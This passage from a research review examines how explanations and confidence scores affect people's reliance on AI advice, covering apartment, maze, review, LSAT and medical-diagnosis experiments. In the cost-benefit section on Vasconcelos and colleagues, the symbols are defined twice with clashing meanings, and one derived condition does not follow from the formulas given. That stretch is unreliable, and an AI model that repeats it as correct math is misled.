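Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part is information overload, in which people make worse decisions because a screen shows more than they can process. On this account, people busy with coefficients fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The second part is anchoring. In Experiments 1 and 2, people who could see the coefficients guessed the model's high prediction fairly well, so they had a high number in mind when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the coefficients wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout,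 so they guessed its prediction too low and had a lower anchor.

Nobody made a guess in Experiment 4 and the gap was as large as before, so the guesses are not needed to produce the effect. The effect of the warning fits the overload account, because a message that points out the layout should matter most to people who would otherwise have missed it. Experiment 3 fits too, because people looked at each apartment before they saw any coefficients that could distract them.

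In Experiments 1 and 2, the visible eight-feature model put the most information on the screen, and on ordinary apartments the people who saw it were worst at guessing its predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data. They also point out that this model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which may have looked like a mistake and put people off. These people also followed the model too little, whereas on apartment 12 people followed it too much.

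The data do not establish that eight coefficients did more harm than two, as we would expect if overload caused the failure on apartment 12. The effect of visibility did not depend significantly on the number of features in either Experiment 1 (p = 0.07) or Experiment 2 (p = 0.13). The largest gap came from Experiment 4, where the model had only two coefficients and a constant. Three numbers seem unlikely to overwhelm anyone, although they might still draw attention away from the apartment.

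A pilot for Experiment 3 suggests another explanation. People estimated each apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-feature model began to make first estimates that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen (p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's coefficients and were using them. Someone who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, even if they notice the layout and have plenty of attention to spare.

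This learned-rule explanation accounts for most of the same results. In the final version of Experiment 3, people made their first estimates before they could learn the rule, so they had those estimates to return to. In Experiment 4, the warning gave people a reason to doubt that the rule applied. The warning was also an instruction to adjust, so its success doesn't prove that people had missed the layout. With the warning, the gap on the smaller apartment fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, but this change could be due to chance.

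The best design depends on which explanation is right. A shorter display should help if people are overloaded. But if they have learned a rule that usually works, a shorter display may teach them that rule more effectively, when they need to know where it fails.

None of the four experiments measured overload directly. All of them used a linear model of prices in one neighbourhood, and the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, with no bonus for accuracy. An estate agent might see at once that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment.

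Reading coefficients can still help people find a model's flaws, which is how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom problem. They had time to look for weaknesses, as a tester would, while the participants were in the position of operators with a series of apartments to price.

### Older studies of information and confidence

Psychologists had found long before that extra information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, each with five options, so guessing would have scored 20% on average. From the first instalment to the last, their average accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence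 rose from 33% to 53%.

Paul Slovic studied eight expert horse-race handicappers, people who predict results from the horses' records. He described the study in a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, which Big Al quotes in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020). Each handicapper picked from a list of 88 variables the five they would most want when judging a race, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would most want. Their average accuracy was no better with 40 variables than with five, but their confidence rose from less than 20% to more than 30%, according to Why We Make Mistakes' *Information Overload* (2009). When they judged the same race twice, their two rankings also differed more when they had more information.

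Slovic said he was studying overload, but the handicappers' average accuracy stayed flat as they received more information. Three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. With only eight people, this is weak evidence that information made anyone worse. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie later ran three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2013). They suggest that people do not account for the limits on how much information they can use.

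Rising confidence can do harm even when accuracy stays the same. According to the Foster School of Business's *Betting on Knowledge*, Darren Bernard and his co-authors found that more public information can leave racetrack bettors worse off because they overestimate their edge. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two.

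The apartment experiments resemble this older work only in part. Oskamp and Slovic gave people more facts about the case and asked how sure they were of their own judgement. In the apartment experiments, everyone had the same facts about the case, the extra information was about the model, and the difference was in how confident people were in the model's predictions. The older studies make it plausible that people misjudge how much extra information helps them, but they don't explain why people missed the error on apartment 12.

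### Measuring attention and effort directly

Three kinds of measurement could help distinguish overload from a learned rule. Researchers could use eye tracking to record where people look, have people rate how much effort the task took, or ask them after each apartment how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had.

| Measurement | If coefficients overload people | If people learn the model's rule |
|---|---|---|
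| Eye tracking | less time looking at the apartment's details | little change |
| Workload rating | higher with visible coefficients | little change, or lower once they know the rule |
| Recall of the layout | worse | intact, but with too high a value on each bathroom |

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used the first two with explanations, though on other tasks. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, put eye-tracking glasses on 16 hospital staff, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Each person reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations and six without. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Even so, when they were shown, the median share of viewing time spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and their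 explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%.

With explanations, people paid less attention to the case and more to the advice, as they would have to if distraction explained the result for apartment 12. But they accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.50) as without (4.44), and felt about equally confident. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that people had less need to check the plan by eye. They counted how many suggestions people accepted but not how many were good, so the study cannot show whether less checking led to more mistakes.

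An explanation can also make people look back at the case more often. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, had 56 medical students and doctors look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card that named the region of the image to check and the signs to look for there. When the advice was wrong, people with the card switched their gaze between the advice and the image 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for people without it. They also looked at the image for 5.12 seconds instead of 4.26. The image took up about the same share of their time, so they looked at it for longer because they spent longer on the case overall. Longer decisions do not fully explain the extra switching, because people with the card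 also switched more often per second (1.09 times against 0.91, p = 0.049).

People with the card rejected wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for people without it. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. The card is more like the warning in Experiment 4 than a list of coefficients, since the card and the warning both show people what to look at in the case. Adding information to the screen apparently doesn't have to distract people from the evidence.

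Results on workload are less consistent. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites earlier research that found no significant difference in mental effort between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's output. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a 2026 experiment with 22 clinicians, flowcharts produced the highest workload ratings and decision trees the lowest. The experiment detected no effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few participants it could easily have missed one. The overload account requires both higher effort and worse decisions as a result of it.

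*Engaging with AI* (2025) calculated an information load for each of six displays. A display of the AI's confidence, which had a low load, improved accuracy (p = 0.004), and so did visual explanations (p = 0.018). But these scores don't measure how much of a display people took in. In the studies behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not read explanations in detail. Someone who ignores a model's coefficients can't be overloaded by them or learn from them. Eye tracking could identify such people, and it no longer requires everyone to come to a laboratory. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tracked the gaze of 50 dermatologists by webcam and used a dedicated device with 25 more to check the method.

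*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the closest recent parallel to the apartment experiments, suggests a third explanation, that extra information persuades people to accept the AI's advice. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The second group accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%, p = 0.04).

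The two separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when they agreed. This suggests that overload wasn't the cause, since conflicting verdicts give people more to work out and should cause at least as much trouble. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason for more confidence, but people seem to have taken it as confirmation. They may have done the same with the apartments, where visible coefficients let them check the model's arithmetic and find that it added up to $1.5 million.

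## Product reviews, law-school questions and mazes, where the cost of checking advice matters

People who saw the apartment model's coefficients could check its arithmetic, but they had nothing on the screen to check the price against. Two well-known sets of experiments suggest that being able to check advice matters a good deal. In the first, which used product reviews and law-school questions, explanations mostly made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the second, which used mazes, explanations sharply reduced over-reliance, but only when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot.

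### Reviews and law-school questions

Earlier studies had often found that explanations raised people's accuracy, but usually with a model far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with explained advice, while the model scored 87.0%. People would have scored higher by accepting all of the model's advice, so explanations could have raised their scores just by persuading them to agree with it more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the model was about as accurate as people.

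The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 people completed each condition. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning.

| Task | Cases per person | People alone (pilot) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
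| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

One group worked alone, and an advice-only group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the basic explanation used LIME to highlight words that supported the predicted label. A second version also highlighted words that supported the opposite label, and an "adaptive" version added those opposing words only when the model's confidence fell below about 89%. Another group saw adaptive highlights that a researcher had picked by hand.

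A researcher wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions because no automatic method at the time could produce reasonable ones. Each explanation was at most two sentences long, and those that argued for wrong options used the same tone as those that argued for right ones. Language models now write such arguments routinely.

Participants had a reason to try to beat the model. They earned five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The model scored 84%, so copying it would not earn them the bonus. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right.

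On beer reviews, people with highlights for the predicted label scored 88%, compared with 82% for people working alone in the main study and 84% for the model. This is complementary performance, meaning that people and the model did better together than either did alone. It did not require the highlights, because the advice-only group, which saw just the recommendation and the confidence score, got 89%. The one-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and the reported statistics leave room for a benefit from highlights of less than one point. Explanations also made no significant difference on book reviews (p = 0.22) or LSAT questions (p = 0.64).

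The advice-only group also saw a confidence score, so the experiment tests what explanations add to a recommendation that already comes with a score. Explanations might add more to a recommendation without one.

The overall scores also combine two opposite changes. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A review has only two possible labels, so each extra mistake people made when the model was wrong meant they had accepted its advice once more. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the eight.

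Book reviews were an exception, with highlights for the predicted label raising participants' accuracy when the model was wrong by 5% compared with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's errors were on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed the errors and learned to discount the model. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

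The adaptive highlights made people agree less often with the model when it was unsure, but didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer. Hand-picked highlights didn't improve accuracy either, but on beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and score.

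### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice about effort. In their cost-benefit framework, a person can accept the advice, use the explanation to check it, or ignore the advice and solve the task alone. They expect people to check when checking takes much less effort than solving the task and a right answer is worth that effort.

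The paper gives this account in words, but a simplified version in symbols makes the conditions easier to see. Let B be the value of a right answer, p the share of advice that is right, s the effort of solving the task and v the effort of checking the explanation. Suppose that checking always exposes wrong advice, and that the person then solves the task correctly. The three options are worth:

- accept without checking: pB
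- check, then solve only if the advice is wrong: B − v − (1 − p)s
- solve alone: B − s

Let p be the probability that the advice is right, v the effort of checking it, s the effort of solving the problem alone, and B the loss from accepting wrong advice. Checking is better than solving alone when v < ps, and better than accepting the advice unchecked when (1 − p)B > v + (1 − p)s. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the first condition requires checking to take less than 80% of the effort of solving. An explanation that takes as long to follow as the problem takes to solve fails that condition, however accurate it is.

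Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes because they could vary the effort of solving and the effort of checking separately. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze, and another listed the steps in words, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

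The five studies had 731 participants in total. The table gives the main differences in over-reliance. A positive number means people in the condition named first accepted more wrong advice.

| Study and maze | Comparison | Difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, easy | no explanation against highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1, medium | no explanation against highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
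| 1, hard | no explanation against highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2, medium | written steps against highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2, hard | written steps against highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4, hard | no explanation against highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| 4, hard | 1-cent reward against 50-cent reward | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These numbers appear to be differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes/no outcomes. If so, the odds of accepting wrong advice on a hard maze in Study 1 were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. For example, a person who accepted half of the wrong advice without the path would accept about 15% with it. By the same conversion, the larger reward in Study 4 would lower that rate from 50% to about 28%.

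Highlighted paths made no clear difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit almost as quickly themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected an effect on medium mazes but did not find one, although the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. On hard mazes, the paths reduced over-reliance in both Study 1 and Study 4. In an exploratory analysis of Study 1, they also raised accuracy on hard mazes.

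Study 2 is the best evidence that the effort of checking matters. Written steps and a highlighted path describe the same route, but a reader has to trace each written step through the maze. Written steps did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, so the information was of little use when it took so much work to check.

In Study 3, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even more obvious. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this display. It is also hard to imagine such a display in a real product, because software that can detect where its path crosses a wall could withhold the recommendation instead.

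The fifth study measured how much its 76 participants valued the explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written steps. These preferences match the account, but the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents on a medium maze and five cents on an easy one.

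Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two studies that tested similar hypotheses with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not appear to be large. They believe the version meant to be hard, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy, since many people reported skimming for key words. They may be right, but the evidence for their account still comes from a task they adopted after a more ordinary one had failed to show the effect. The results are convincing for mazes, but it is much less clear how far they extend to reading, where checking is harder to separate from solving.

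The account suggests why Bansal and colleagues found so little benefit. Most people can judge a beer review by reading it, so highlights save little effort. An LSAT question is harder, but following an argument for one of the options may take about as much thought as answering the question. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos adds that few techniques produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggests that developers build more of them.

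Another difference, though, is that every wrong recommendation in the mazes came with a visibly broken path, whereas a wrong recommendation in the reviews could come with highlighted words that supported it. Making those words easier to read would not have helped anyone who read no further.

### A path through a maze and a list of weights

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer. Both had worked on the study of reviews and LSAT questions.

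If a model says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check the answer by following the line to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. They don't need to know how the model found the route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but may take extremely long to find.

Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the weight it gave to age, criminal record and other features. Even if the list describes the model's calculation perfectly, a judge could agree with every weight and still not know whether this defendant will reoffend.

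Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on more than its format. If a highlighted sentence from a trusted source names Albert Einstein's birthplace, readers can use it to verify an answer about where he was born. But they can't verify that a film review is positive from highlighted praise for the special effects, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the advice in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and people in those studies also achieved it when shown only recommendations and confidence scores.

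The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the outcomes were known. At least one of their positive cases is also open to dispute, which matters because there are only five. They count a 2019 trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as showing complementary performance, but Bansal and colleagues had listed it among studies that showed none, and noted that it did not report the model's exact accuracy on the questions people saw.

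A more serious objection is that no one can verify the right answer to many important decisions at the time. Two loan applicants can look identical on paper, yet one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld accept that verification is of limited use in such cases. Their argument may well be correct about loans, but a loan officer can take little from it except not to expect much from explanations.

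They also argue that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could reasonably expect, rather than by how the case turned out. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. Following the model is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong, although a study that measures over-reliance would count this as a failure.

Checking an explanation may also show that the explanation is wrong without showing whether the answer is. In a maze, a path through a wall proves that the model's route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Someone who rejects the recommendation because of the bad route could then reject a right answer. This problem didn't arise in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, because right recommendations always came with correct paths. Real models can give a right answer with a wrong reason, and then the person has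 to solve the problem from the beginning.

Even people who can verify a model's advice perfectly must still solve the problem themselves when the advice is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every right answer. A person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and a person who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both would rely on the model almost perfectly, but their accuracy would rise by only 2 and 5 percentage points.

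The claim that explanations help *only* through verification is probably too strong. People can sometimes reject advice because the reason for it is absurd, as the students did when they saw that the husky classifier relied on snow. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations can help by revealing a glaring error, but they think this is rare because models often make bad decisions for credible reasons. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using feature-based and example-based explanations. They treat a person's intuition, which may come from experience or knowledge of the subject, as an important factor in when that person overrides a model. The same highlighted region of a scan might therefore alert a radiologist but reassure a layperson.

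The argument could also become circular if people call an explanation verifiable just because it worked. Fok and Weld reduce this risk by making a testable prediction. Suppose people must say which of three exits has the shortest route from the entrance. Showing them the shortest route to each exit should produce complementary performance, but showing only the route to the model's chosen exit should not, because they can't tell whether another exit is closer.

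In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on explanations produced after the fact. The people who certify the system would then do much of the checking that otherwise falls to the operator handling a single case. A hospital could learn from these tests how often a model is right, but a doctor would still need some way to judge the recommendation for a particular patient.

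### Showing a confidence score instead

A confidence score is an obvious alternative to an explanation, because people can read it at a glance. It gives the model's estimate of how likely a recommendation is to be right. The score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the recommendations with a score of 80% are right.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores with 72 crowd workers. Participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then decided whether to use the model's answer instead of their own. Those who saw a score read that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. Half the participants made this choice without seeing the model's prediction.

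People who saw confidence scores switched to the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). The effect was similar whether or not people could see the model's prediction. The scores helped people match their reliance to the model's reliability, but their final answers were no more accurate.

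The researchers' data suggest that this happened because the model did better than people at every level of confidence. Overall, it was right on 75% of the cases and people on 65%. When the model was very confident, people already agreed with it on most cases, so a score could correct few mistakes. When it was unsure, the cases were hard for people too, and rejecting its advice usually meant replacing a poor guess with a worse one. A score that tells people when to use their own judgement helps only if their judgement is better than the model's on those cases.

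In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed bar charts of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The charts did not produce the same change in switching or improve accuracy, but only nine people saw them, far too few to rule out a useful effect. The charts also showed the model's confidence only indirectly. A reader could estimate it by adding up the bars on each side, but people without training might not think to do so. They may have looked at the longest bar instead, and marital status was often a sensible reason for a prediction whether or not the model was confident.

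Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied the effect of misleading confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles in a two-step workflow. For each puzzle, a scripted AI recommended one of five answers and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. It was right on half the puzzles. The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true.

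| | Calibrated labels (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated labels (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice (index) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (index) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Each index compares the harmful response with the helpful one, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when right advice was labeled low-confidence, but usually switched when the advice was labeled high-confidence. Wrong advice also did more harm when it was labeled high-confidence, although most people who had started with the right answer still kept it.

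Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence labels were unreliable, based partly on slightly lower usefulness ratings for miscalibrated advice (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation is that participants followed high-confidence advice and disregarded low-confidence advice. They would then do well when confidence matched correctness and badly when it didn't, without noticing any difference. The usefulness ratings depended much more on the label itself, averaging 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

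The 20-point gain probably overstates what a real confidence score could achieve. The calibrated labels in effect showed perfectly whether the advice was right, whereas advice with an accurate score of 80% is still wrong one time in five. Some of the gap may also reflect the puzzles themselves, because they appeared in a fixed order and different puzzles had different kinds of label. The experiment shows that misleading confidence is much worse than accurate confidence, but it had no condition without labels, so it does not show how much accurate confidence adds to a recommendation alone.

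Bansal and colleagues' review classifiers give a more realistic idea of what confidence scores can offer. Their raw scores were poorly calibrated and also had to be corrected. After the correction, the less confident half of the reviews contained seven of the eight errors for both beers and books, which helps explain why highlights could add so little. But the classifier was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so rejecting all its low-confidence advice would have been a mistake. The eighth error was in the more confident half, where the score gave people no reason to check the advice, whereas in a maze they could have seen that the path went through a wall.

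## Medical diagnosis with explanations of right and wrong advice

Checking a written argument for a medical treatment takes medical knowledge, and the people who most need the advice have the least. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave such arguments to 257 medical students in China in their fourth to sixth years of study. The explanations made the students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

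### Choosing a medicine with an AI's help

The students had to choose a medicine, although the paper calls their decisions diagnoses. Each student answered 15 questions from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education and professional exams. Every question described a patient and offered five treatments, only one correct. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had answered the whole bank in advance and got 73.4% right. The students averaged 61.7% on ten questions from the same bank before the main experiment, so most of them had something to gain from the advice.

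The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and the other two saw the AI's top two choices with a percentage for each. In each pair, one group also read a written explanation.

For each question, students first divided 100 points among the five treatments according to how likely each was to be right. They then predicted how concentrated their points would become once they had advice. After seeing the advice, they divided the points again. They learned the correct answer at the end of each question, and they earned more the closer their points came to it.

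One question concerned a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation listed his test results, described his triglycerides as far too high and his LDL cholesterol as slightly too high, and gave his high risk as the reason to start with a statin such as atorvastatin. A student could check every test result against the case, but had to answer the question itself to judge whether the statin should come first.

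| | Advice only | With explanation | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (2,827 decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points (4.9 to 7.7) |
| AI wrong (1,028 decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points (−8.0 to −1.8) |

Accuracy is the average share of points that students put on the correct treatment, so a student who gave it 60 points scored 60% on that question. The gain is more certain than the loss. A regression that allowed for differences between students estimated a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4, with a confidence interval for the loss of 0.3 to 8.6. The abstract of *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same paper, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, although its results table has the averages shown here.

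Explanations had their largest effects when the AI's advice differed from the student's first choice. When the student started out wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised the share of points on the correct treatment from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student started out right and the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. The gain and the loss were about the same size, but the paper's averages imply that the first situation was far more common, making up about 29% of all decisions, compared with about 8% for the second. Schemmer and colleagues, whose two measures of reliance separate the same situations, also found a gain with right advice, but no clear loss with wrong advice.

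### Where the benefit would disappear

With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the net gain from explanations is

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same, an AI that was right about 44% of the time (4.9/(6.3 + 4.9)) would produce no net gain.

The effects would probably change with a worse AI or more skilled users. Students saw the correct answer after each question, so they would have noticed a worse AI making more errors and might have discounted both its advice and its explanations. Skilled doctors would start out right more often, leaving fewer mistakes for explanations to correct and more right answers for them to overturn, so their break-even point could be well above 44%.

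The break-even point also depends on how one measures accuracy. The average share of points on the correct treatment rewards overconfidence. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student with no other information gets the highest average by putting all 100 points on its choice, and is then certain and wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. The formula that determined the students' pay penalises this. In yuan per question, it works out as

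payment = 1 + 2A − C

where A is the share of points on the correct treatment and C is the sum of the squares of the five shares. C is 1 when all the points are on one treatment and 0.2 when the student spreads them evenly, and the paper uses it as its measure of confidence. Explanations raised average confidence whether the AI was right (from 0.890 to 0.922) or wrong (from 0.840 to 0.886).

With the paper's averages in this formula, explanations raised the payment from 1.86 to 1.95 yuan when the AI was right and lowered it from 0.45 to 0.30 yuan when the AI was wrong. Explanations therefore raise the average payment if the AI is right more than about 60% of the time. An accuracy of 73% is still above that break-even point, but by a much smaller margin.

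Neither group used the advice especially well. Students learned from the instructions that the AI was right more than 70% of the time. Someone with no medical knowledge could have put 70 points on the AI's first choice every time, divided the rest equally, and averaged about 1.55 yuan per question. Students averaged 1.48 without explanations and 1.51 with them.

### How far the students overrated the AI

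Khanna and colleagues estimated how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was from how far the student's points moved. Suppose a student gives the AI's choice a share p of the points before the advice and a share q afterwards. If the student follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then

q = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)/4)

where m is the accuracy the student attributes to the AI. The 4 appears because a wrong AI could have picked any of the other four treatments. The researchers solved for m. For example, a student who moves from 30 points to 85 is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its own formula gives 77%.)

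| Accuracy implied by students' revisions (true figure 73%) | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

When the AI's advice was right, students who saw explanations treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, a result emphasised in the paper. But students without explanations already overrated it by 10.9 points, so the explanations added only 4.3 points. When the advice was wrong, explanations added 3.4 points to an existing error of 2.8 points.

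This method also counts any large revision as a mistake. If an explanation reminds a student of a treatment guideline, the student has a good reason to revise more than the AI's average accuracy alone would justify. Khanna and colleagues attribute the results to explanations that are equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong. They assume this in their theory, and it is plausible for a fluent language model, but nobody in the experiment rated how convincing the explanations were.

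Adding percentages to the advice did not prevent the harm. When the AI's first choice was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points that students put on the correct treatment by 6.6 percentage points among those who saw percentages and by 3.1 among those who saw a single recommendation. The paper concludes that percentages make explanations more dangerous, but each reduction has a standard error of more than two points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Without explanations, students who saw percentages put 18.2% of their points on the correct treatment, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. Explanations lowered the 18.2% to 11.6%, so students who saw both percentages and explanations did no worse than those who saw only a recommendation.

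### Skill and confidence

The researchers also split the students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers and by their confidence in those answers. The table shows the effect of explanations in each group.

| Students' first answers | AI right | AI wrong | Net at 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
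| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Students who were confident but often wrong gained the most, because right advice with an explanation corrected many of their errors. Students who were accurate but unsure lost the most when the AI was wrong. They kept 22.4% of their points on the correct treatment without explanations, but only 10.0% with them.

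Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations help confident students and harm competent ones, but the evidence for overall harm is weak. The analysis was exploratory, the loss of 0.7 points has a standard error of about two points, and the paper's conclusion lists a gain of 1.0 for the same group. For the most accurate quarter of students, the effects were +4.2 points with right advice and −10.0 with wrong advice. That works out to an overall gain of 0.4 points, although the paper reports a loss of 2.0. A safer conclusion is that skilled students gained little on balance and had more to lose from wrong advice.

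Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. These novices did not show the large benefit that Khanna and colleagues found for less accurate students, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest gain.

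Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people and primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease with help from an AI. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the Chinese experiment. The experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 found that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Professional experience therefore seems to protect people from a persuasive explanation, but it also makes explanations less useful to them. The accurate students in the Chinese experiment had done well on exam questions but did not have years of practice.

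### The estimates in dollars

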